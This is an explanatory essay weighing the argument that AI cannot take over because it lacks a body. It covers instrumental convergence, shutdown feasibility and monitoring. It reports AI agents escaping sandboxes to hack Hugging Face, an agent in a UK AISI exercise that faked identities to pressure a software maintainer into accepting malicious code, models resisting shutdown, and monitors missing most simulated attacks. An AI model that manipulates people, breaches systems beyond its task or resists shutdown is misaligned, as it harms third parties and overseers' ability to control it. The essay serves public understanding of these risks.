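# The argument that AI cannot take over because it has no body

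## What the skeptics claim

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. Some safety researchers consider this a serious danger. Other researchers and writers think it implausible, and one reason they give is that AI lacks embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts in the physical world. They argue that a program in a data center can calculate and converse but has no physical means of seizing power.

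The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave a compact version of the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He wrote that even if an AI system tried to exercise a will to power, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. To improve itself, the system would have to build faster processors to run on, the infrastructure that supplies it and the robotic limbs that connect it to the world. He argued that it could do none of this unless the people it threatened first put much of the world's machinery under its control. Much of the dispute is about how easily an AI system could get people to help it.

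Pinker's brain in a vat lacks hands and a supply chain, but he does not think a mind needs a body to think. He opens the same essay by defending the computational theory of mind, which holds that knowledge, reasoning and purpose are all forms of information processing that a machine can carry out as well as a brain can. Other skeptics argue instead that a system that has never handled anything cannot understand the world well enough to run it.

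### Four claims and how they fit together

People who say that AI cannot take over because it has no body usually run together four claims:

1. Understanding: without a body, a system cannot learn enough about how the world works.
2. Motive: an AI system has no drive to take over. A drive here is a standing motive, such as self-preservation or dominance, that does not depend on the task in hand.
3. Action: software cannot act physically, and people can switch it off.
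4. Upkeep: AI runs on chips, power stations and data centers that human workers maintain, so it would die without them.

Skeptics say that AI lacks understanding, motive, the ability to act and the ability to keep running without people. If takeover requires all four, an AI that permanently lacks even one of them cannot take over. A skeptic can therefore be wrong about three of them and still be right that takeover is impossible, so anyone who thinks it is possible has to answer all four claims.

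The same structure means that takeover cannot be more likely than the least likely of its requirements. Four requirements at 50 percent each would give a probability of about 6 percent only if they were independent. They almost certainly are not, because a system that understood engineering and people very well would also be better at getting machines built and at talking people into building them.

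The argument depends on the premise that takeover requires all four, which is easy to accept without noticing. One can answer a claim by showing either that AI has or will have the thing in question, or that takeover does not require it. An AI system that ruled over living people, for example, could still use their labor.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, arrived at a similar list in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team examined only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They concluded that an attempt would fail unless the AI had four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support once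 society began to collapse. Vermeer also thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The list therefore identifies ways an attempt could fail but does not show that it would.

### What each claim would rule out

Vermeer's list concerns extinction, the death of every human, which is a narrower outcome than takeover. Extinction would be very hard to cause. His team estimated that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They judged that even launching all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would most likely not kill everyone. They found two methods that might, a combination of engineered pathogens and the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases, but both would be immensely hard to carry out. These are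 decent reasons to doubt extinction, but they have little bearing on takeover, because conquerors have seldom needed to kill everyone they conquered.

A writer for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, argued that an AI would be taking a risk if it killed all humans before it could run its own supply chain. This gives a system that cares about its own future a reason to keep people alive and working. A ruler can have the same reason, so needing people for upkeep does not rule out a takeover. A system that does not care about its future would not have this reason to spare people, and the same writer points out that some humans commit murder-suicide.

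The motive claim does not rule out human misuse. If AI systems never want power, they will not take it on their own account, but a person could still order one to kill as many people as possible. That would be a catastrophe of human misuse rather than an AI takeover. Most of the skeptics discussed here accept that misuse is a real danger, but they doubt that it threatens the human species.

A claim may also be true now and false later. Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which developers first train to predict text. Developers also turn these models into agents, systems that take actions over many steps toward a goal, for example by running software. In 2019 Pinker could describe AI systems as restricted to mapping well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, with little ability to leap to problems they were not set up to solve.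 That does not describe the agents of 2026. His point about processors and robotic limbs is unaffected by this change because it never depended on how clever the software was, but it could also become false if people build the robots and automate the factories for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Who relies on what

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, bases his argument on understanding and motive. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases hers mainly on understanding. Steven Pinker relies on motive, action and upkeep, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee relies on upkeep.

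LeCun and Mitchell gave their reasons in interviews that The Hub, a Canadian outlet, recorded in June 2023, shortly before they took part in a public debate. Mitchell argued that humans learn how the world works by physically intervening in it from infancy, and that much of what they learn this way is never written down. Language models train passively on text, so she doubted that they could have the same kind of knowledge. She also made the motive claim, saying that current systems have no desires or agency of their own, but she limited it to the present and declined to guess about AI in 500 years.

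LeCun told his interviewer that language models lack essential components of human-level intelligence. He expected people to build superhuman systems eventually, but he thought those systems would be harmless. He said that the urge to dominate evolved in social species such as baboons and chimpanzees, that orangutans lack it, and that engineers would have no reason to put it into a machine.

LeCun, Mitchell and Pinker also give reasons that don't depend on embodiment. LeCun compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets, which took a long engineering effort that succeeded, and added that well-meaning people would outnumber and outspend the bad actors. Mitchell relied on the resilience of complex societies. Pinker pointed to a culture of safety that has cut deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.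 He also advised against building an all-powerful, tamperproof computer.

### The Munk Debate

The debate, held in Toronto on June 22, 2023, was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after. The resolution was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the resolution, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

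Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) first reported a final vote of 61 to 39, but a reader then passed on the organizer's corrected tally of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

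It is hard to conclude much from a net swing of three percentage points. The voting system broke down at the end, so the audience voted later by email, and nobody outside Munk Debates, the organizer, knows how many did. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing cannot establish that, because people may have changed their minds in both directions and cancelled each other out. In both votes, about two thirds of voters accepted the resolution.

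Von Wendt, who describes himself as heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark, reports that the two skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed with each other. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but held that people would keep it docile. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. They were therefore denying different requirements for a takeover, and evidence that AI is advancing quickly would weaken her position much more than his.

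The two sides also sometimes discussed different outcomes. In the interviews by The Hub, the moderator defined an existential risk as the end of human civilization or a setback from which it never recovers. Mitchell took it to mean something that would essentially kill off all of humanity, and found that too extreme to believe. Tegmark described companies, armies and governments handing their decisions to AI because those that refuse get outcompeted, until people no longer control the future. He called this loss of control the first step toward extinction. Bengio disputed the claim about motive, saying that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal because an agent has to survive until it achieves the goal.

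### Where the two sides part

A live debate is a poor way to find where two lines of reasoning diverge. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find that point systematically, using the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running series of interviews that often last two or three hours. They first posted the study in December 2025 and have since expanded it to cover episodes 1 to 493, except for two that were unavailable.

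The researchers treated each opinion as a conclusion resting on a chain of premises, and sorted the premises into facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. Two language models independently extracted the chains from summaries of what each guest had said, and a third compared their work and settled the result. This yielded 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, 209 of them on existential risk. The researchers then formed 9,182 pairs, each matching an optimistic conclusion on existential risk with a pessimistic one. In 7,526 of these pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For each inconsistent pair, the models looked for the premises that clashed, and marked a clash as a root if settling earlier disagreements would not resolve it.

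Causal claims accounted for 40 percent of the roots and forecasts for 26 percent, although they made up only 29 and 11 percent of the premises in the chains. Facts about the present or past went the other way, with 39 percent of the premises and 19 percent of the roots. Value judgments supplied 11 percent. The two camps mostly want the same things, then, and part over how AI systems will behave and how fast they will arrive. (A fifth of the roots is still a fair amount of disagreement about facts.)

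Arguments about bodies are rare in this material. Truong and colleagues also grouped the optimists' arguments by mechanism and counted the speakers behind each. Five speakers argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans. Four relied on human oversight, including the ability to unplug a system. One argued that AI could not survive without human infrastructure. One argued that intelligence arises from the interaction of brain, body and environment, so improving any single part soon runs into bottlenecks elsewhere. Ten saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

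These numbers describe the reasons guests on one podcast chose to give, which may not be their best or their real ones. The extraction seems sound: two doctoral students checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196. The labels are more debatable. For example, LeCun's premise that social species are hardwired to dominate, and that people have no significant incentive to build the same desire into AI, is labeled a fact in the study but could equally be labeled a causal theory.

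That premise comes from the pairing that the researchers describe in most detail, LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. The researchers traced the two men's disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of threats and countermeasures holds for a disaster that allows no second chance. None of these questions concerns a body, and no step in Yampolskiy's chain of reasoning is a reply to the premise about dominance.

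## Whether AI without a body can understand the world or want power

LeCun and Mitchell both doubt that a system can learn from text how the physical world works, but they disagree about what such a system is missing. LeCun thinks it lacks a world model, an internal representation it could use to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, and he is trying to build one. Mitchell thinks it lacks the experience of living among objects and people, which would be much harder to provide.

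### LeCun's missing world model

LeCun wants machines to plan as people do, using a world model, which he defines as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). People use a world model when they pick up a full mug of coffee. They know that tilting the mug will spill the coffee, so they can reject that way of lifting it without trying it.

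A language model learns from a different task, predicting the next word. It can learn from thousands of descriptions of spilled coffee, but they leave out most of the physical detail involved in handling a cup. Martin Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told O'Brien that lifting a cup is much harder than predicting words because it involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup.

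Companies now announce "world models" fairly often, but most of these announcements give little evidence of whether anyone has built what LeCun has in mind. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the startup World Labs, divides the products into three kinds. Renderers make virtual scenes that look right, simulators represent a scene's physical structure faithfully, and planners try to predict what a robot or agent should do. Renderers currently sell best but are of little use for training robots. LeCun's definition is closest to a planner.

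At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He also said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has made the same point for years with other comparisons, saying that a house cat understands the physical world better than a language model does, and that machines could pass the bar exam before anyone had a robot that could clear a dinner table.

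An AI can watch the world through a camera, though, without having a body. LeCun's argument is about text as a source of knowledge, so it might not apply at all to a system that learned from video in a data center. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has reportedly raised $1 billion to build world models. The company intends them for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. By LeCun's own account, the obstacle to understanding the world would disappear if AMI Labs or a competitor succeeded.

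In his 2023 interview with The Hub, LeCun also bet that language models of the current type would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that are easier to control and can perhaps reason and plan. The bet runs until mid-2028, and as of December 2026 language models still underlie the leading agents. In the same interview he called them "intrinsically unsafe" and said that they would remain so if developers reached human-level intelligence by scaling them up, which he did not expect. He based his confidence that advanced AI will be safe on a different design, but admitted that nobody knew whether it would work because nobody had built it. So if he is wrong about what language models can come to understand, he also loses much of his reason for that confidence.

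### Mitchell's case for a body and a social life

Mitchell's objection would still apply to an AI with a good world model. She told Nordell (2025), in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, that brains evolved to control bodies, and that AI researchers have assumed since the field began that they could separate intelligence from "all that body stuff" and put it in a computer. She contrasted children, who experiment, with language models, which need roughly 5,000 times as many words as a child encounters by age ten.

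That ratio shows that the models learn inefficiently, but they could still end up knowing as much, since a company can buy more text and electricity.

Mitchell puts at least as much weight on society as on the body. She told Nordell that a lone human is not very smart and that people get most of their ability from language, tools and one another's specialized knowledge. She cannot fix a broken leg, for example, but she knows how to find a doctor. This describes human intelligence well but is a weaker argument against today's AI agents, which can also look up a doctor and routinely use written knowledge and software tools.

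She then extends the argument to values. A rule such as "do no harm" is hard to apply because vaccinating a child causes brief pain for a larger benefit, and concepts like fairness and trust also depend on context. She is unsure how a machine could learn these concepts without acting in the world, though she adds that it might be possible. If she is right, that is a reason to worry, because a system could become very capable at engineering or persuasion while still understanding harm only crudely.

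The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) makes this point against her in *Munk AI debate*. He splits common sense into knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowledge of what one ought to do, such as not murdering a friend for his possessions. High-functioning sociopaths have the first kind and know about the second, but it doesn't motivate them. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers find new techniques to prevent it. His example shows that having a body and a social life doesn't guarantee decency, but since it involves people who have both, it can't show that a machine would acquire factual common sense without them.

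Mitchell still holds the broad view of intelligence. She said in the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) that cognitive scientists mean much more by the word than solving tasks. But in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview recorded in July 2026, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could take AI this far. About five years earlier, she had told the same interviewer that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance from one domain to another. Asked whether that was still true, she said she did not know how to apply the idea of transfer to a model trained on nearly everything. She called it creative when an AI system solved the unit distance problem, an old question of the mathematician Paul Erdős, by joining two areas of mathematics.

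Much of her criticism is now about how researchers measure AI's abilities. She describes AI as an alien kind of intelligence and wants researchers to test it with the controls that psychologists use in experiments with babies and animals. In one case, an AI system that seemed to reason well about scientific diagrams could still answer the questions when researchers withheld the diagrams, because it had found some accidental link between the wording of the questions and the answers.

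### Learning by acting on a screen

Mitchell treats acting in the world as the way to learn about cause and effect. A software agent, too, can act and observe what happens, though in a digital world. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that this is enough. By grounding they mean a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them. If an agent deletes a file and then finds that a program no longer runs, it has learned something about the file that does not depend on how people write about files.

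Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Language models can already predict without grounding. The other three require an environment that responds to the agent according to stable rules, and that environment can be digital. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that runs on a server and has to earn money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each earns, and asks a cooperative person to transfer funds or get past a check for bots. The person only follows the agent's instructions.

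The argument depends on its definition of intelligence, as its authors acknowledge, and someone who counts bodily skill as part of intelligence will not accept it. They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. They also concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That answer supports their thesis, but a takeover might require physical intuition.

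ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence on whether current models can learn by intervening. It puts an AI system in unfamiliar on-screen environments that it has to figure out by trying actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent, according to results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected. Astra reached 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

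Models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it in only eight months, without acquiring bodies. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat patterns from text. Mitchell's question about controls still applies, because part of the gain may come from developers training their models on similar puzzles.

A test on a screen also cannot measure physical skill, because nothing in it has weight or friction, wears out, or slips. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game has learned about cause and effect, but it has not shown that it could feel when a bolt is about to strip. How much this matters depends on whether the system has to do such work itself or can get someone else to do it.

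Pinker adds a limit that also applies to minds with bodies. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster cannot replace the tests. A field trial of a crop takes a growing season however quickly a computer analyzes the results. This is a serious problem for very fast scenarios such as the forecast *AI 2027*, which Pinker (2026) quotes at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In that scenario, an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills almost everyone. But an AI could run many experiments at once and draw on much of what people have already discovered. The limit would therefore slow a takeover, perhaps by years, but not rule it out.

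### Where a drive would come from

The second claim is that an AI system would have no wish to rule the world even if it came to understand it well. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American, gives a fuller version of his remarks about baboons and orangutans. It argues that intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and that natural selection built those goals into their nervous systems as instincts. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it and does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do."

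Pinker also distinguishes intelligence from motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Most safety researchers would agree with this part of his argument.

Zador and LeCun support their case with the example of Asian elephants. Females are intelligent and cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is tied more to testosterone than to intelligence. The example also supports the conclusion that animals compete for dominance when it benefits them. Elephants evolved this behavior over many generations, but a capable planner might quickly work out when dominance would be useful, without any hormone.

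Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) presents a stronger link between drives and bodies. It draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the enactive approach, a research program that traces thinking back to how living things maintain themselves. A cell must take in matter and energy to keep rebuilding itself, but it must also stay separate from its surroundings or it will dissolve into them, so it survives by regulating what crosses its membrane. Things are good or bad for the cell because its existence is always at risk.

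A language model's words do not maintain the machinery that produces them, and a wrong answer does not make its chips decay. Di Paolo thinks that an AI could care about its survival only if it had a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, and could fail. The body need not look human, and he considers such a machine conceivable. He adds that it would be a poor servant, because it might suggest that someone else do a risky job.

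This may well be the right account of caring. The essay also concludes that self-preservation can't be a subgoal at all, but that does not follow. A chess program protects its king without caring about the king, because losing the king means losing the game. An AI system could protect itself in the same way.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The chess program illustrates instrumental convergence, the standard reply to the evolutionary argument. This thesis extends Bengio's point about self-preservation to other means, such as gaining resources, that would help achieve very different goals. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public Facebook argument from 2019 in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this reply to LeCun and Zador. He asked them to consider a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee.

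Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not. A person on the way will switch it off with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the person first. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, a love of power or any feelings about the person.

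Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. In the same terms, if retaliation would stop the robot from fetching the coffee with probability *r*, pressing the button yields 1 − *r*, and the robot should press it only if *r* is smaller than *p*. The threat of retaliation is therefore a good reason for a weak robot to behave, but a worse one as the robot gets stronger and *r* falls. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

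LeCun's main answer was that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. If they subtract a penalty *c* for disabling a person, pressing the button yields 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. But a robot that can lock a door between the person and the switch without penalty still expects to score 1, so the engineers have to think of the door too. LeCun accepted that they would miss some cases and said they should be able to add new terms to the objective later. But a robot that pursues only its current objective also has a reason to prevent such changes, because it might not get the coffee under a new objective.

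He also pointed out that the robot's reason to survive ends once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied always has a reason to survive.

The one real case in the exchange was Facebook, LeCun's employer at the time, which he said had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because a company full of capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since people noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Both descriptions are accurate, and people were able to make the correction because the system did not resist it.

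Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun said they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should instead have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for an AI system, or that the system will learn to seek it.

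Turner's question matters more now, because nobody builds today's agents by writing down one reward for them to maximize forever. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a person who goes to get someone a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate the world's resources, and that the thesis rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence. But people hold back partly because they care about many things besides the coffee, while Russell's robot has no other goal. Language models may have picked up some human restraint from human writing, and some human ambition too. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, and researchers disagree about what the results mean.

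LeCun plans to avoid language models and their habits, and to build AI that is obedient by design. Byrnes agrees that language models are a dead end but thinks LeCun's proposed replacement would pursue its own interests with callous disregard for people. He considers this their most important disagreement, because LeCun's other reassurances depend on LeCun being right about it. For example, LeCun expects good AI systems to defeat bad ones, which requires somebody to know how to build a powerful system that is reliably good.

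### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed the people who built the agents' sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed." He said such incidents were "totally preventable."

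He may be right about motive. His account does not require a survival instinct or a wish to dominate, and the hack alone is not evidence of either. Nor does the hack prove that AI has developed a will of its own.

Forlini's description of the hacking as autonomous also fits Russell's argument closely. If he is right, the agents, like Russell's robot, did what they were asked only in the sense that they pursued the task, and they broke into another company's systems along the way. If somebody at OpenAI instead told the agents to attack Hugging Face, the incident was human misuse and has little bearing on either side's view of motives.

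The incident counts most against LeCun's forecast about engineers. In 2019 he thought that only stupid or incompetent people would build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, and in 2023 he told The Hub that developers would keep early systems in a sandbox while they gradually made them smarter. Now he says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint that week, but saw the problem as a reason to fear that AI could do great harm. The failures were preventable, but LeCun's optimism was partly a prediction that people would prevent them.

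He can fairly reply that nobody lost control of anything permanently, and that engineers learn from accidents, as they did with jet engines. That reply relies on people being able to contain and correct the systems they build, rather than on those systems lacking a drive. Mitchell, who sees no will to survive in current systems, told Quanta Magazine that letting them loose with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing."

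## Whether AI without a body can act, and whether people can switch it off

Mitchell's worry about the bank account assumes that software can do serious harm without hands, which other skeptics doubt. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes predicting the world from steering it. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it cannot drive the car or clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and actuators (parts that move things, such as motors). The reviewer argues that language models only predict, and that the parts of an agent that set goals and carry out plans are conventional software that engineers write and can inspect.

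That description of agents is out of date, because the trained model now does most of the planning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest public model can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. The point about actuators still holds, because a program cannot turn a valve unless somebody has connected the valve to a computer or the program can get a person to turn it.

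### A population confined to the internet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied to the objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a similar population of AI systems, because either group could earn money from research and trading, recruit people, and operate robots and military equipment remotely.

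In his reply, Karnofsky accepts much of what Pinker said about a brain in a vat. He agrees that an AI without a body would need human cooperation, at least at first, but he expects that the AI would get it by paying, threatening or deceiving some people.

He calculates the size of the population from two numbers, both based on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that training the first system able to do whatever a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

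This is an illustration from 2022. It assumes that a single training run produces such a system around 2036, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, which is Cotra's central estimate, there would be 30 million copies instead. Karnofsky notes that using all of her central estimates would raise the total, because her estimate of the computing needed for training is also higher. He also assumes, without addressing motive, that the systems work together to overthrow humanity. 300 million copies of one model would be less formidable than 300 million different experts, because the copies would share the same blind spots.

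### What agents have managed so far

*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing Karnofsky's remote worker. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

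A system that can do this can earn money, and some of what it produces, such as a product design, is one step away from a physical object. But it still fails on most projects, and Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labor and any project that required dealing with people. The agents did not have to find a client, hire anyone or keep anyone's trust, which are the things Karnofsky's scenario depends on most. AI systems have also made some progress at operating machines. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a robotics test called RoboDojo Sim, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version, but the robots in that test are simulated.

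In July 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure a real person, though nobody had asked it to. It was taking part in a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

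The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had also misconfigured some runs by mistake, so the task appeared to have no permitted solution. However, the agent also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

This is far from a takeover. The agent could not get one cautious person to approve a piece of code, and it could not stop UK AISI from shutting it down. But when it needed a person to do something it could not do alone, it tried to manipulate one into doing it. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

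### "Just unplug it"

If an AI system did start to gather power, people could presumably turn it off. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, responded to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by asking whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and then "go about turning these computers off." Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quoted the remark in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who spoke in a 1951 radio talk of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. It is still popular, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "we'll have a little gear" to stop a robot that misbehaves.

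Shermer argued more broadly that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events, so it won't happen if any one of them doesn't. But a successful shutdown also requires a chain of events, since people have to notice the danger, agree to act, reach every copy, bear the loss of the service, and do all of it in time.

An AI system that acquires money, machines or computing power will probably leave traces. AISI's security staff spotted unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and ended every run within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun misbehaving on July 25. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models went unchecked for four days, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

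Monitoring has improved since then, and OpenAI told Axios that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic reported less reassuring results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It ran each of 40 simulated attacks ten times against its automated monitoring, which caught 8 every time and missed 20 every time.

People can also notice the damage without knowing what is causing it. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until about a week of game time had passed. One of the main lessons was the need to attribute the attack correctly.

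People may still hesitate once they know the cause. OpenAI has a sensible rule for this. When its monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so indecision leads to a pause. Agreeing to shut down an entire product is much harder. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the decision to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA's leaders declined to delay despite explicit warnings about the cold, and to the evacuation of New Orleans, which the mayor did not make mandatory until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived. The harm from stopping is certain and falls on particular people, such as customers and shareholders, while nobody can point afterwards to the disaster that stopping prevented.

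The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and soon had to take him back. A reader objected that the board failed because it had no good reason to offer, and that people would support switching off an AI if there were a good reason to. This seems right if the AI has openly attacked people, but less convincing if it has only behaved suspiciously, which is when a shutdown would be easiest.

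AI's lack of a body is most clearly a weakness when it comes to protecting its hardware. The leading models need specialized chips, most of which sit in large data centers that are hard to hide. A program would struggle to stop people from taking physical control of these machines, as HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* points out. Karnofsky concedes that most servers may be concentrated in a few areas, and that shutting those areas down could drastically reduce the number of AI systems.

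Reducing the number of copies may not be enough to ensure that people can switch an AI off, and developers already spread their models widely for commercial reasons. Vox notes that Claude and ChatGPT each run across several data centers. According to Second Thoughts, shutting down GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, would have required OpenAI to close several separate services, get Microsoft to close its own, and find experimental copies that the two companies may not have cataloged. Even a simple shutdown can be reversed by accident. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, and mistakenly put it back online about a week later.

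Several proposals would make copies of an AI easier to shut down. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should work only with a valid license. That could cut off computing power wherever the chips were, but the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

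*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines more extreme measures against an AI that has already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer told Vox that people propose "these wild options as viable possibilities." A pulse or an internet shutdown would also disable many systems people depend on, including some they would need for the recovery.

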